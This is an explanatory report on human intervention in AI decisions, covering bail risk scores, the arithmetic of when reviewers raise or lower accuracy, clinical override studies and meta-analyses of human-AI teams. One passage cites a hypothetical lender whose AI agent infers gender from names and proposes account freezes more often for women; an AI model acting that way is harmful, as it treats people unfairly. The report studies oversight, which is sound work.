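# Human control and AI autonomy: when intervention lowers accuracy and when it weakens perceived objectivity

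## What human intervention is and what it is meant to achieve

Human intervention in an AI system is any act by which a person approves, changes, stops or replaces what the system decides or does. Bail is a useful example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person may go home before trial, and on what conditions. Some courts give the judge a score to help with this, such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR, an American initiative that helps courts with pretrial practice, explains the calculation in *How the PSA Works*. The PSA uses nine facts, including the person's age, any pending charge, past convictions and past failures to appear in court. Each fact carries points, which are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, for the likelihood of missing a hearing and of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

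The judge is given a number and has the power to depart from it, as does an official with a far more elaborate system. Their positions are the same even though a clerk could calculate the judge's number by hand and many people would hesitate to call that AI.

A locally written table then matches the scores to a presumptive level of release, from no conditions to regular monitoring. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives an example of where that goes wrong. Someone with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so the table alone would release that person with few or no conditions. The judge can choose a more restrictive level, but the guide tells courts to keep such departures rare, since otherwise "exceptions may overshadow the rule" and decisions become inconsistent.

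The judge's power to change the decision can correct a mistake or introduce one, because a judge's sense that somebody is dangerous may be wrong where the score was right. This power also affects how people see the decision, since two defendants with identical scores who are released on different conditions may well conclude that the outcome depended on which judge they got. In this report, the reviewer is the person who checks an AI decision and can change it, and the decision subject is the person the decision concerns, such as a defendant, a patient or a job applicant.

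### The forms it takes

The simplest form of intervention is approval, where nothing happens until the judge signs each release order. In an override, the reviewer replaces the system's decision with their own. Adjustment lies between the two. The reviewer starts from the system's number and changes it, for example by going up one release level for a violent charge or taking a few thousand dollars off a credit limit. Even a small adjustment matters as much as an override when it moves a case across a cut-off.

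Other forms of intervention don't require a person at every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. People can also set rules beforehand. For instance, a county might decide that certain violent charges call for a higher release level regardless of the scores. A commentary on Singapore Law Watch gives an office example, in which an AI assistant may spend $20 on stationery without asking but should ask before spending $20,000.

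Sometimes people can intervene only by setting a rule in advance. A self-driving car's emergency braking is over before anyone could react, so, as Baum and Laux point out, people have to set the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also count retraining or redesigning the system as intervention, although that usually comes too late for the case that prompted it.

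### In, on and over the loop

Writers on AI policy usually sort these forms by where the person stands in relation to a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback trains the model. So people who use the phrase often mean different things by it.

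The cleanest test, from Baum and Laux, is what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is issued, the person is in the loop and works as a gate, like a judge who has to sign each order. If the decision goes ahead anyway, the person is on the loop and works as a switch, like a judge who has one hour to object before an automatic release. The two arrangements might produce identical results on a quiet day, but on a busy day the gate creates a backlog and the switch allows releases that nobody has examined.

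The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use it for people who set objectives and review performance in aggregate, and this report does the same. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses it for a supervisory role, which sounds closer to "on the loop". According to *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), European guidelines of 2019 use "human-in-command" for the person with ultimate authority. Baum and Laux would place most of these roles under "on the loop", since the process runs without the person, and would ask instead whether anyone can act before a particular decision takes effect. A weekly check of a batch of decisions can still correct individual cases if it happens before their release, but a day after release it can only improve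 the next batch.

| Position | In a bail system | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge signs each release order | No release | Approval without thought when cases pile up |
| On the loop | An official watches automatic releases and can halt one | The release goes ahead | Attention fades |
| Over the loop | A policy team writes the release table and reviews success rates | Releases continue under the existing rules | Harm to one person comes to light late |

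The failures in the last column come from Darapaneni and colleagues. The first explains a complaint in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose title plays on "greenwashing", argues that the phrase "human in the loop" is now used to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The complaint is reasonable, because a person can act as a gate, approving every action before it goes ahead, without reading a single file. Baum and Laux say outright that someone who rubber-stamps every decision is in the loop but is not overseeing anything.

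### What intervention is for

Most people would first say that human intervention is meant to catch errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes humans as a fallback when a system breaks down and as a check on inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. In the bail case, a person might notice that a missed hearing on the defendant's record belongs to another man with the same name.

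A reviewer can also bring in facts that the system lacks, even when the system has worked as its designers intended. *State v. C.W.*, an appeal under the New Jersey bail law that took effect in 2017, raised the question of how much a defendant's juvenile record should count. Judge Sabatino noted that this record was "not numerically reflected" in the risk scores. Under the statute, the court must consider the risk assessment before deciding, but it then weighs all the circumstances, including whatever the prosecutor or the defendant provides. APPR also wants judges to consider the person's job, housing and family life, which the PSA leaves out.

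Another purpose is answerability, which means that somebody should be able to give the reasons for a decision and take the blame if it was a bad one. Organisations find this purpose the easiest to fake. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose reviewer goes through about three hundred AI proposals in a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each if the day is eight hours long. They call this person a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a system's failure without the authority or the information to prevent it. Faas and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that sets four requirements for an overseer to be more than a crumple zone. The person needs the means to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do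 the job properly. The lender's reviewer has, at most, the means to change the outcome.

Finally, a human gives the decision subject someone to appeal to. A defendant can explain to a judge, but not to a points table, that he missed the hearing because he was in hospital. The other side can also appeal, as the State did in *State v. C.W.* because the trial court had refused to keep the defendant in jail.

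Lawmakers have turned some of these purposes into legal duties, often together, under the single word "oversight". But an arrangement can serve one purpose and not another. A judge who agrees with every score adds nothing to accuracy, yet the defendant still has a person to address. An engineer who retrains a faulty model may correct thousands of future decisions without being answerable to any of the people affected. Whether human control "works" therefore depends on which purpose is meant.

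### Two ways to rely badly, and two standards of success

Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a judge lets the low score for the violent charge stand because the table produced it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. A judge with this tendency would reject a sound score because of how the defendant looked in court.

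Automation bias and aversion are both hard to diagnose from one case. A judge who agrees with the score may have checked it and found it right, and a judge who overrides it to raise the release level for a first-degree charge is using information that the score leaves out. Either pattern shows only over many decisions, and only with some way of telling who was right. The same person can also accept the machine's mistakes and reject its better answers. Warning judges that the score is fallible may therefore reduce some complacency but also encourage overrides that make decisions worse. Faas and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, between automation bias and people ending up doing everything themselves, as a main concern of older research on automation.

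Success also has two common definitions. Augmentation means that the human and the AI together do better than the human alone. Synergy means that together they do better than either does alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge working unaided gets 70 cases in 100 right, and that the AI alone, meaning the system's output with nobody changing it, gets 80. If the judge gets 76 right with the AI's score, that is augmentation but not synergy, and the court would have made four fewer mistakes by following the score every time. If the judge gets 84 right, that is synergy. The pair's accuracy depends on how often the reviewer corrects the system's wrong answers and how often the reviewer changes right answers to wrong ones.

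Which of these standards is fair depends on the alternative. If no court would let a score decide bail by itself, the realistic comparison is with the unaided judge, and 76 is an improvement. If the court could let the system handle routine cases, 76 means that it is giving up accuracy to keep human review. It may still accept that loss for the sake of answerability or appeal, but it should do so knowingly. Gaube and colleagues rank what oversight can achieve from least to most demanding: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, which requires the overseer to step in on wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone.

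### Accuracy, impartiality and perceived objectivity

Supporters of bail scores tend to praise them as both objective and accurate. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission (2020) reports their argument that objective, data-driven tools predict better than individual decision-makers. Critics dispute this. The supporters' argument treats at least three things as one, though a person who changes a decision can affect each of them separately.

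Actual accuracy is how often decisions fit the facts. For bail, that means whether people return to court and commit no crimes while released, though nobody can observe what a person kept in jail would have done. Actual impartiality is whether like cases are treated alike, regardless of whom the decision concerns. Perceived objectivity is observers' belief, which may be mistaken, that a decision follows from the facts and a consistent rule, regardless of who runs the process.

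A correction can raise accuracy but lower perceived objectivity. For example, a judge might rightly set stricter conditions for one defendant because of a confidential juvenile record, while another defendant with the same scores gets lighter ones. People in the public gallery would see no reason for the difference. Banning all departures from the table would remove that suspicion, but the court would again release the defendant in the first-degree case with few or no conditions.

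Making a score more impartial can make it less accurate. Suppose one group misses hearings more often than another, and the score is calibrated, meaning that a 5 stands for the same risk in both groups. A larger share of the first group will score 5, including more people who would have come back, so that group will face more false alarms. In a worked example by Darapaneni and colleagues, the group with the higher base rate had a false-positive rate (the share of harmless people whom the score marks as risks) 2.86 times that of the other. Equalising the two rates worsened both calibration and accuracy. Whether the result is more impartial is also disputed. Someone from the second group who now faces stricter conditions than a person from the first group with the same score would say it is not.

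Intervention can also make decisions more impartial while making them look less objective. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender that keeps no record of gender, so its customers have good reason to think gender plays no part in its decisions. Its AI agent nonetheless infers gender from names, and at equal repayment risk it proposes freezes and collections more often for accounts it classes as women's. If the lender has its staff reverse those proposals, women are treated more fairly, but any customers who notice see only employees changing the computer's answer for some people and not for others.

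## When a human reviewer raises or lowers accuracy

Human review raises accuracy only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Three numbers are enough to tell whether this happens: the accuracy of the AI alone (*a*), the share of the AI's wrong answers that the reviewer corrects (the catch rate, *c*), and the share of the AI's right answers that the reviewer makes wrong (the false-override rate, *f*).

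After review, the right answers are the ones the AI got right and the reviewer left alone, plus the ones the AI got wrong and the reviewer fixed:

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Subtracting the AI's own accuracy, *a*, leaves the difference the reviewer makes. It is positive only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

The left side counts the mistakes the reviewer fixes and the right side the mistakes the reviewer introduces.

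Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its mistakes but wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of the wrong answers and spoils 45 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. The reviewer rarely overrides a right answer but still does slight harm, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

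The same reviewer would raise the accuracy of a weaker system but substantially lower that of a stronger one. The table keeps the catch rate at 40%. The break-even rate is the false-override rate at which the reviewer introduces as many errors as they fix.

| AI alone | Mistakes fixed per 1,000 cases | Break-even false-override rate | Accuracy if the reviewer wrongly overrides 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
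| 80% | 80 | 10% | 84% |
| 90% | 40 | 4.4% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% | about 94.5% |

To raise accuracy, a reviewer needs a catch rate more than four times their false-override rate when the AI is 80% accurate, more than nine times at 90%, and more than ninety-nine times at 99%. Reviewers may change their habits as the system improves. Someone who works with a 99% accurate system might learn to override it less, which would help. But their catch rate could easily fall too, because it is hard to stay alert for a mistake that comes up once in a hundred cases.

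### When some mistakes cost more than others

So far every mistake has counted the same. If a mistake the reviewer fixes would have done harm *K* on average, and a mistake the reviewer introduces does harm *L* on average, review is worthwhile only if (1 − *a*)*cK* > *afL*. In the 90% example, the reviewer fixes 40 mistakes and introduces 45, so review is worthwhile when the fixed mistakes would have done over 12.5% more harm on average than the introduced ones do.

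If the 40 repairs are all tumours that the AI missed, and the 45 wrong overrides only send healthy people for another test, most hospitals would accept the lower accuracy. If the wrong overrides are real tumours that the AI found and the reviewer dismissed, the reviewer does harm under any sensible weighting of the errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) make a similar point about radiology and bail in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They say it may make sense to keep people involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided they reduce the rare and very harmful errors. An overall accuracy score can't show whether they do, so that needs separate evidence. Review also takes time on every case, including the great majority where nothing changes.

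### Different mistakes, and knowing which are which

Reviewers are unlikely to fix a mistake they would have made themselves. The invented judge from the previous section gets 70 cases in 100 right unaided, and the AI gets 80. If the judge would also get wrong all 20 cases that the AI gets wrong, choosing between their answers can never get more than 80 right. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 6 cases, and a perfect choice between their answers would get 94 right.

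Making that choice is the hard part, and having different information is not enough if the judge can't tell when it matters. If their mistakes are independent, the judge and the AI disagree in 38 cases. The AI is right in 24 of those and the judge in 14. A judge who tossed a coin over each disagreement would get 75 right answers on average, halfway between the judge's own score and the AI's. To beat the AI alone, the judge has to pick the right answer in at least 25 of the 38.

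Following whichever party is more confident, the human or the AI, can produce less accurate decisions than either would make alone, even when both are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. A party is calibrated if, for example, the things it gives a 95% chance of being true turn out to be true 95% of the time. The theorem covers any fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, it will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations.

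A reviewer's confidence can match her accuracy across many cases but still be too high in the cases where she disagrees with the AI. Suppose a doctor feels 95% sure about each of 100 patients and is right about 95 of them. The AI disagrees with her about eight of these patients, including the five she got wrong. She is right about only three of the eight, although she feels as sure about them as about the rest.

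The theorem makes an exception for complete certainty, because a calibrated party is never wrong when it is completely certain. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party should decide and the other should override only obvious mistakes. A reviewer who did this would keep the false-override rate close to zero and accept a modest catch rate, which suits a very accurate AI. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and doesn't show how often the ordinary rules fail in practice. It also covers only rules that use nothing but the two probabilities. A reviewer who opens the file may find a reason to trust one side, and an organisation with records of both parties' past answers can learn where each tends to be right.

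Without such records, even a perfectly rational person may struggle to use an AI's advice safely. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) models someone who makes numerical forecasts and sees the AI's forecast without knowing how good it is. This person wants to use the AI in a way that is guaranteed not to make their forecasts worse on average. If they knew the AI's record, any new information in its forecast would help them. If they don't, they can still get this guarantee as long as the AI's forecasts follow the truth at least a little and its errors aren't positively correlated with their own, meaning that the AI doesn't tend to guess too high whenever they do. To get it, they remove the part of the AI's forecast that they could have predicted from their own, then adjust their forecast slightly in the direction of what is left.

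When the errors do have a positive correlation, the guarantee holds only if

γ < δ × V

Here γ (gamma) is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors, or how far they go wrong together. δ (delta) is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and V is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. So a person can tolerate more overlap in errors only if the AI is better or the person is worse, and either condition strengthens the case for letting the AI do the job. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has a related result. Once the AI's precision passes a threshold, its expected error is smaller than that of the person and the AI together, and the threshold is higher for a more precise person.

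Byun and Wilder also found that people's errors on forecasting and social-science questions were positively correlated with those of large language models. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. This suggests that a person and a language model may not naturally compensate for each other's errors.

### The conditions for synergy, and seven clinical studies

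Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly what synergy requires in yes-or-no decisions. In their set-up the person first judges the case alone, then sees the AI's answer, and then a final decision follows. Assume for now that whenever the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the one they agree on. Synergy then occurs if and only if two conditions hold:

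- Human Correction: when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more than half the time.
- Algorithmic Correction: when the final decision sides with the AI against the person's initial view, the person was wrong more than half the time.

Human Correction alone is necessary and sufficient when the AI is more accurate, and Algorithmic Correction alone is when the person is more accurate. Human Correction is equivalent to the inequality at the start of this section, because overrides repair more answers than they damage exactly when more than half of them are right. Campagner and colleagues also prove a general version for reviewers who sometimes reject an answer that both parties had agreed on. This version also compares how many of those changes correct errors with how many introduce them.

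They tested the conditions on seven clinical studies and published counts detailed enough to calculate the catch rate and the false-override rate for each study.

| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Catch rate | False-override rate | Break-even rate | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80.2% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 20.0% | 16.3% | 77.3% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 70.0% | 59.3% | 28.6% | 17.3% | 12.2% | 66.4% |
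| Bleeding in bowel videos | 83.5% | 73.0% | 48.6% | 16.3% | 9.6% | 77.9% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 80.8% | 77.7% | 39.4% | 9.9% | 9.4% | 80.3% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80.0% | 82.6% | 62.8% | 10.4% | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Colorectal lesions | 72.9% | 76.9% | 41.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| Spinal X-rays | 77.8% | 78.8% | 85.9% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 88.2% |

The clinicians did better with the AI than without it in every study. But their involvement lowered accuracy compared with the AI alone in the first four studies and raised it in the last three.

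The knee and colitis studies are easy to compare because the AI was about 80% accurate in both and the clinicians had similar catch rates. On the knee scans, clinicians corrected 203 of the AI's mistakes but changed 249 of its right answers to wrong ones. In the colitis study, they corrected 546 mistakes and introduced 360. Almost all of the difference comes from the false-override rate, which was about twice as high for the knee scans. The knee radiologists had a slightly higher catch rate, so a hospital that measured only that rate would have rated them slightly better than the colitis clinicians.

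The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in the four studies with losses and less accurate in the three with gains, though only by a point for the X-rays. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that people come to rely too heavily on a strong AI and stop correcting it.

The studies' own counts suggest that these clinicians trusted the AI too little, not too much. When radiologists had read a knee scan correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they still kept their answer in 238 of 284. In the other three studies with losses, clinicians switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in about 15% of the cases where they could have. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer in 59% to 66% of cases.

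A simpler explanation is that when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, it is right in most of their disagreements. A reviewer who usually sticks to their first opinion will then lose more accuracy than they gain, even if they have good reasons in a particular case. The clinicians also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. Five of the seven studies, including all four that found losses, used a simulated AI, which may have made mistakes on different cases than a real system would.

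### What two meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale in their 2024 meta-analysis. It covers 106 experiments from 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this is mostly evidence about reviewers.

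The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that the average is 2.3 points below the one it is compared with. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Hedges' *g* does not measure the share of decisions that got worse.

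People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), so there was clear augmentation. On average, they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describe a meta-analysis in which AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and update the result as new studies appear. It covers only peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. The October 2026 run contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation was *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and for those synergy was *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

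An automated review can make mistakes that nobody notices. To check for them, the researchers had a second agent, built on another company's model, review 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. The results are reassuring about the numbers the original agents extracted, but less so about eligible studies those agents may have missed.

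The confidence intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap, so the difference doesn't establish that people and AI now work together less well than before. In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, but the newer figure gives little reason to think that the rise continued.

### Which party was better alone

In the 2024 data, the most important factor was whether the human or the AI performed better alone. Human-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer (*g* = −0.54), but did better than either alone when the human was (*g* = 0.46).

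One research team in that data ran the same experiment on several tasks, each time with an AI that was 73% accurate. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, but they would have got 73% by accepting all of its answers. When the task was to identify birds, people got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI.

Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, explains in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, although the meta-analysis doesn't test it. A more mechanical reason is that a person who makes the final decision can always fall back on their own judgment. This fallback already matches the standard the pair has to beat if the person is more accurate than the AI, but falls below it if the AI is more accurate.

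Synergy also varied with the kind of task. It averaged −0.27 for decisions and 0.19 for creative tasks such as writing, although the second estimate rests on only 34 effect sizes and may really be zero. Most of the reviewers in this report make decisions, so the negative figure is the relevant one. In the 2024 data, showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no detectable difference to synergy. In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, and dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. The researchers treat these newer results as exploratory. They tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the task may differ from the others in other respects.

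### How far to trust the averages

The evidence doesn't show that people should stop interfering with AI systems, partly because the standard is so strict. An experimenter can mark all the answers and then see whether the person or the AI did better, but a hospital or a court has to choose beforehand. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can measure synergy when making a decision, because doing so requires the right answers, and anyone who had those wouldn't need the AI. If an organisation doesn't know whether the person or the AI is more accurate, using both may be a sensible hedge, even if their combined accuracy falls between the two. The people who checked hotel reviews with the AI's help ended up much closer to the AI's 73% accuracy than to the 55% people achieved alone.

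The standard can also be too lenient. Ferrario and colleagues note that a human and an AI who both perform poorly can meet it by doing slightly better together, and that it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort required. A reviewer who adds half a percentage point of accuracy but doubles the time per case meets the standard, though few organisations would consider the gain worth the expense. Better overall accuracy can also hide worse results for one group of people.

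The results also vary widely between experiments. In both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. Among the 315 comparisons in the 2024 data that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the human-AI pair beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44%. A loss is therefore more common than a gain, but the difference is too small to assume a loss in a particular workplace without measuring.

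The newer estimate for synergy is also based on few experiments. In the 2026 data, only 54 measured the AI alone, while 451 allowed a comparison with unaided people. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they suspect it will do best. If so, the average loss would overstate the loss in a typical application, though nobody has shown this.

The experiments also use tasks with known answers. A photograph of a bird gives the person and the AI much the same information, and the experimenter knows the species. Reviewers at work often know things that the system doesn't, like the judge who can take a juvenile record into account, and this ought to raise their catch rate. But they may also be tired, rushed or prejudiced. Records of bail and hiring overrides, which the next section examines, give a better idea of the net effect than laboratory tasks can.

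### Whether reviewers can learn

Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to improve at the task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people had one session with no practice, worked through about 30 cases and got no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

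The estimate for synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it. The difference of 0.34 has an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, so there may be no real difference. In studies where the AI explained its answers, the difference was larger, with synergy at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. The 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval also includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether it was a good one. Without feedback, people have difficulty telling whether a persuasive explanation supports a right or wrong answer.

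Their result is promising but far from settled. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors from the 2024 analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they can't replace an experiment.

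Only three of the studies made it possible to follow people case by case. In those, people learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals to learn from. This learning reduces false overrides and raises the joint accuracy of reviewer and AI towards that of the AI alone. To exceed the AI's accuracy, reviewers must also learn which of its answers are wrong, which requires feedback on their overrides. Some jobs provide that feedback within days, but judges get none on the defendants they keep in jail.

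## Why people override the wrong decisions

Reviewers usually override an AI because something they know seems to matter more than its score, such as a detail a judge noticed in the charge sheet or something a manager learned from meeting the applicant. Economists use the term "private information" for information that a reviewer has and the system lacks, such as the hospital stay that explains why a defendant missed a hearing.

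But judges also know irrelevant facts that the score leaves out, such as the defendant's haircut or a murder on last night's news. If these facts sway the judge, they add noise, which is variation in decisions unrelated to whether defendants come back to court. Judges may find it hard to tell these facts from useful private information, because both feel like something the machine overlooked.

When reviewers override an AI for reasons unrelated to whether its answer is correct, they are as likely to override a right answer as a wrong one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, about nine in ten of these overrides introduce a mistake. To do better, reviewers need to know something about which answers are wrong.

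### Reviewers with nothing to add

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) studied the simplest kind of reviewer, one with no private information. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. A rank of 70 means a better result than 70% of test-takers. Participants earned more if their guesses were close.

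Each participant worked through 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the student's race, favourite subject and number of friends who weren't going to college. Participants could choose to receive an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers had picked human estimates that were within two percentiles of the model's, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

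An experiment randomly assigned 108 people to a group that could use a model's estimate only unchanged and 184 to a group that could adjust it. People who couldn't adjust the estimate chose the model 66% of the time. Letting people adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points, so a company that wants its staff to use an algorithm has some reason to let them change the output.

Letting people adjust the predictions also made them slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with adjustment and 17.4 without, and chance alone would produce a difference of this size about one time in 25. But the people who could adjust were more confident in their predictions, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group.

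People changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they were bad at choosing which ones to change. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles from the truth, and 64% of the rest. They also made smaller changes to the worst estimates, moving them by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others.

The model had used the same nine facts as the participants, so a large error probably meant that the student had done much better or worse than anyone would expect from the profile. Participants could not have learned that from the screen. They also tended to leave very high and very low estimates alone, which suggests that they reacted to how an estimate looked.

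Participants might have done better if they had known the students, as a teacher would, or had learned how their earlier predictions turned out. Sele and Chugunova gave them no feedback because many real reviewers get none. Their experiment is therefore a fair model of someone who checks a score using only the facts that went into it, but not of a reviewer who can also draw on a file or an interview.

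### Confidence and suspicion

People can also be sure they know something when they don't. Lie detection is a good test of this because decades of research suggest that untrained people do no better than chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a lie-detection program was 69% accurate by itself. When people could overrule or adjust its verdicts, accuracy fell to about chance.

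In their own experiment, 373 people each judged ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car crash. Half of the accounts were deceptive. Next to each account, a slider from "lie" to "truth" showed an AI verdict that the researchers had made up. The AI was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for the others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

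Participants answered on the same kind of slider. The researchers scored the answers by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1, but the scores aren't percentages of right answers. The accurate AI scored 0.90, and the people who used it scored 0.76. The inaccurate AI scored 0.54, and the people who used it scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance.

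People resisted accusations of lying most. On a 100-point scale, users of the accurate AI moved its "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards "truth" on average, but moved its "truth" verdicts only about 3 points the other way. They also moved further from an accusation when the AI displayed higher confidence in it. This is less damning than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so high-confidence accusations were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones.

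Loconte and colleagues consider caution about calling someone a liar a likely reason people softened the accusations, but it doesn't explain why AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.76. AUC depends only on the order of the accounts, and softening every accusation by the same amount would have left that order nearly unchanged. Participants must often have disagreed with the AI about which accounts were true.

Overconfidence is part of the reason. After the task, participants compared their own performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the algorithm was better) to 10 (they were better). Even those with the 89% accurate AI rated themselves slightly better than it, with an average of 5.95. People who rated themselves more highly also moved further from the AI's verdicts, though the correlation was modest, at 0.34. Participants weren't paid for accuracy and nobody suffered from a false accusation, so investigators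 with real cases might behave differently.

People can have good reason to distrust an AI and still be no better at finding its mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had participants guess occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When an explanation showed that the AI had relied on words that revealed gender, participants considered it less fair and overrode it more, but they were no better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

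Their suspicion was reasonable, because a system shouldn't need the word "she" to tell a professor from a teacher. But a system that relies on gender will still get many answers right, and the explanation doesn't show which ones. The extra overrides countered some recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, so they could make the results fairer to women without making them more accurate.

### Trusting the machine where it is wrong

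Reviewers can also intervene too little in the cases that need it. The maths experiment provided weak evidence of this. People who changed an estimate moved it about 0.9 percentiles less if it came from the model than if it came from a person, even though the two estimates were almost identical.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, looked for the same thing in 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was harsh; the rest saw work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was lenient. The 5 was labelled, again at random, as coming from a colleague or from an AI. The teachers then gave their own grade.

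The teachers needed no private information to grade fairly, because they could count the correct answers. Even so, when the proposed grade was harsh, their own grades differed from the fair one by an average of 1.38 points if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. The unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the proposed grade was lenient, the gaps were 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which is no clear difference.

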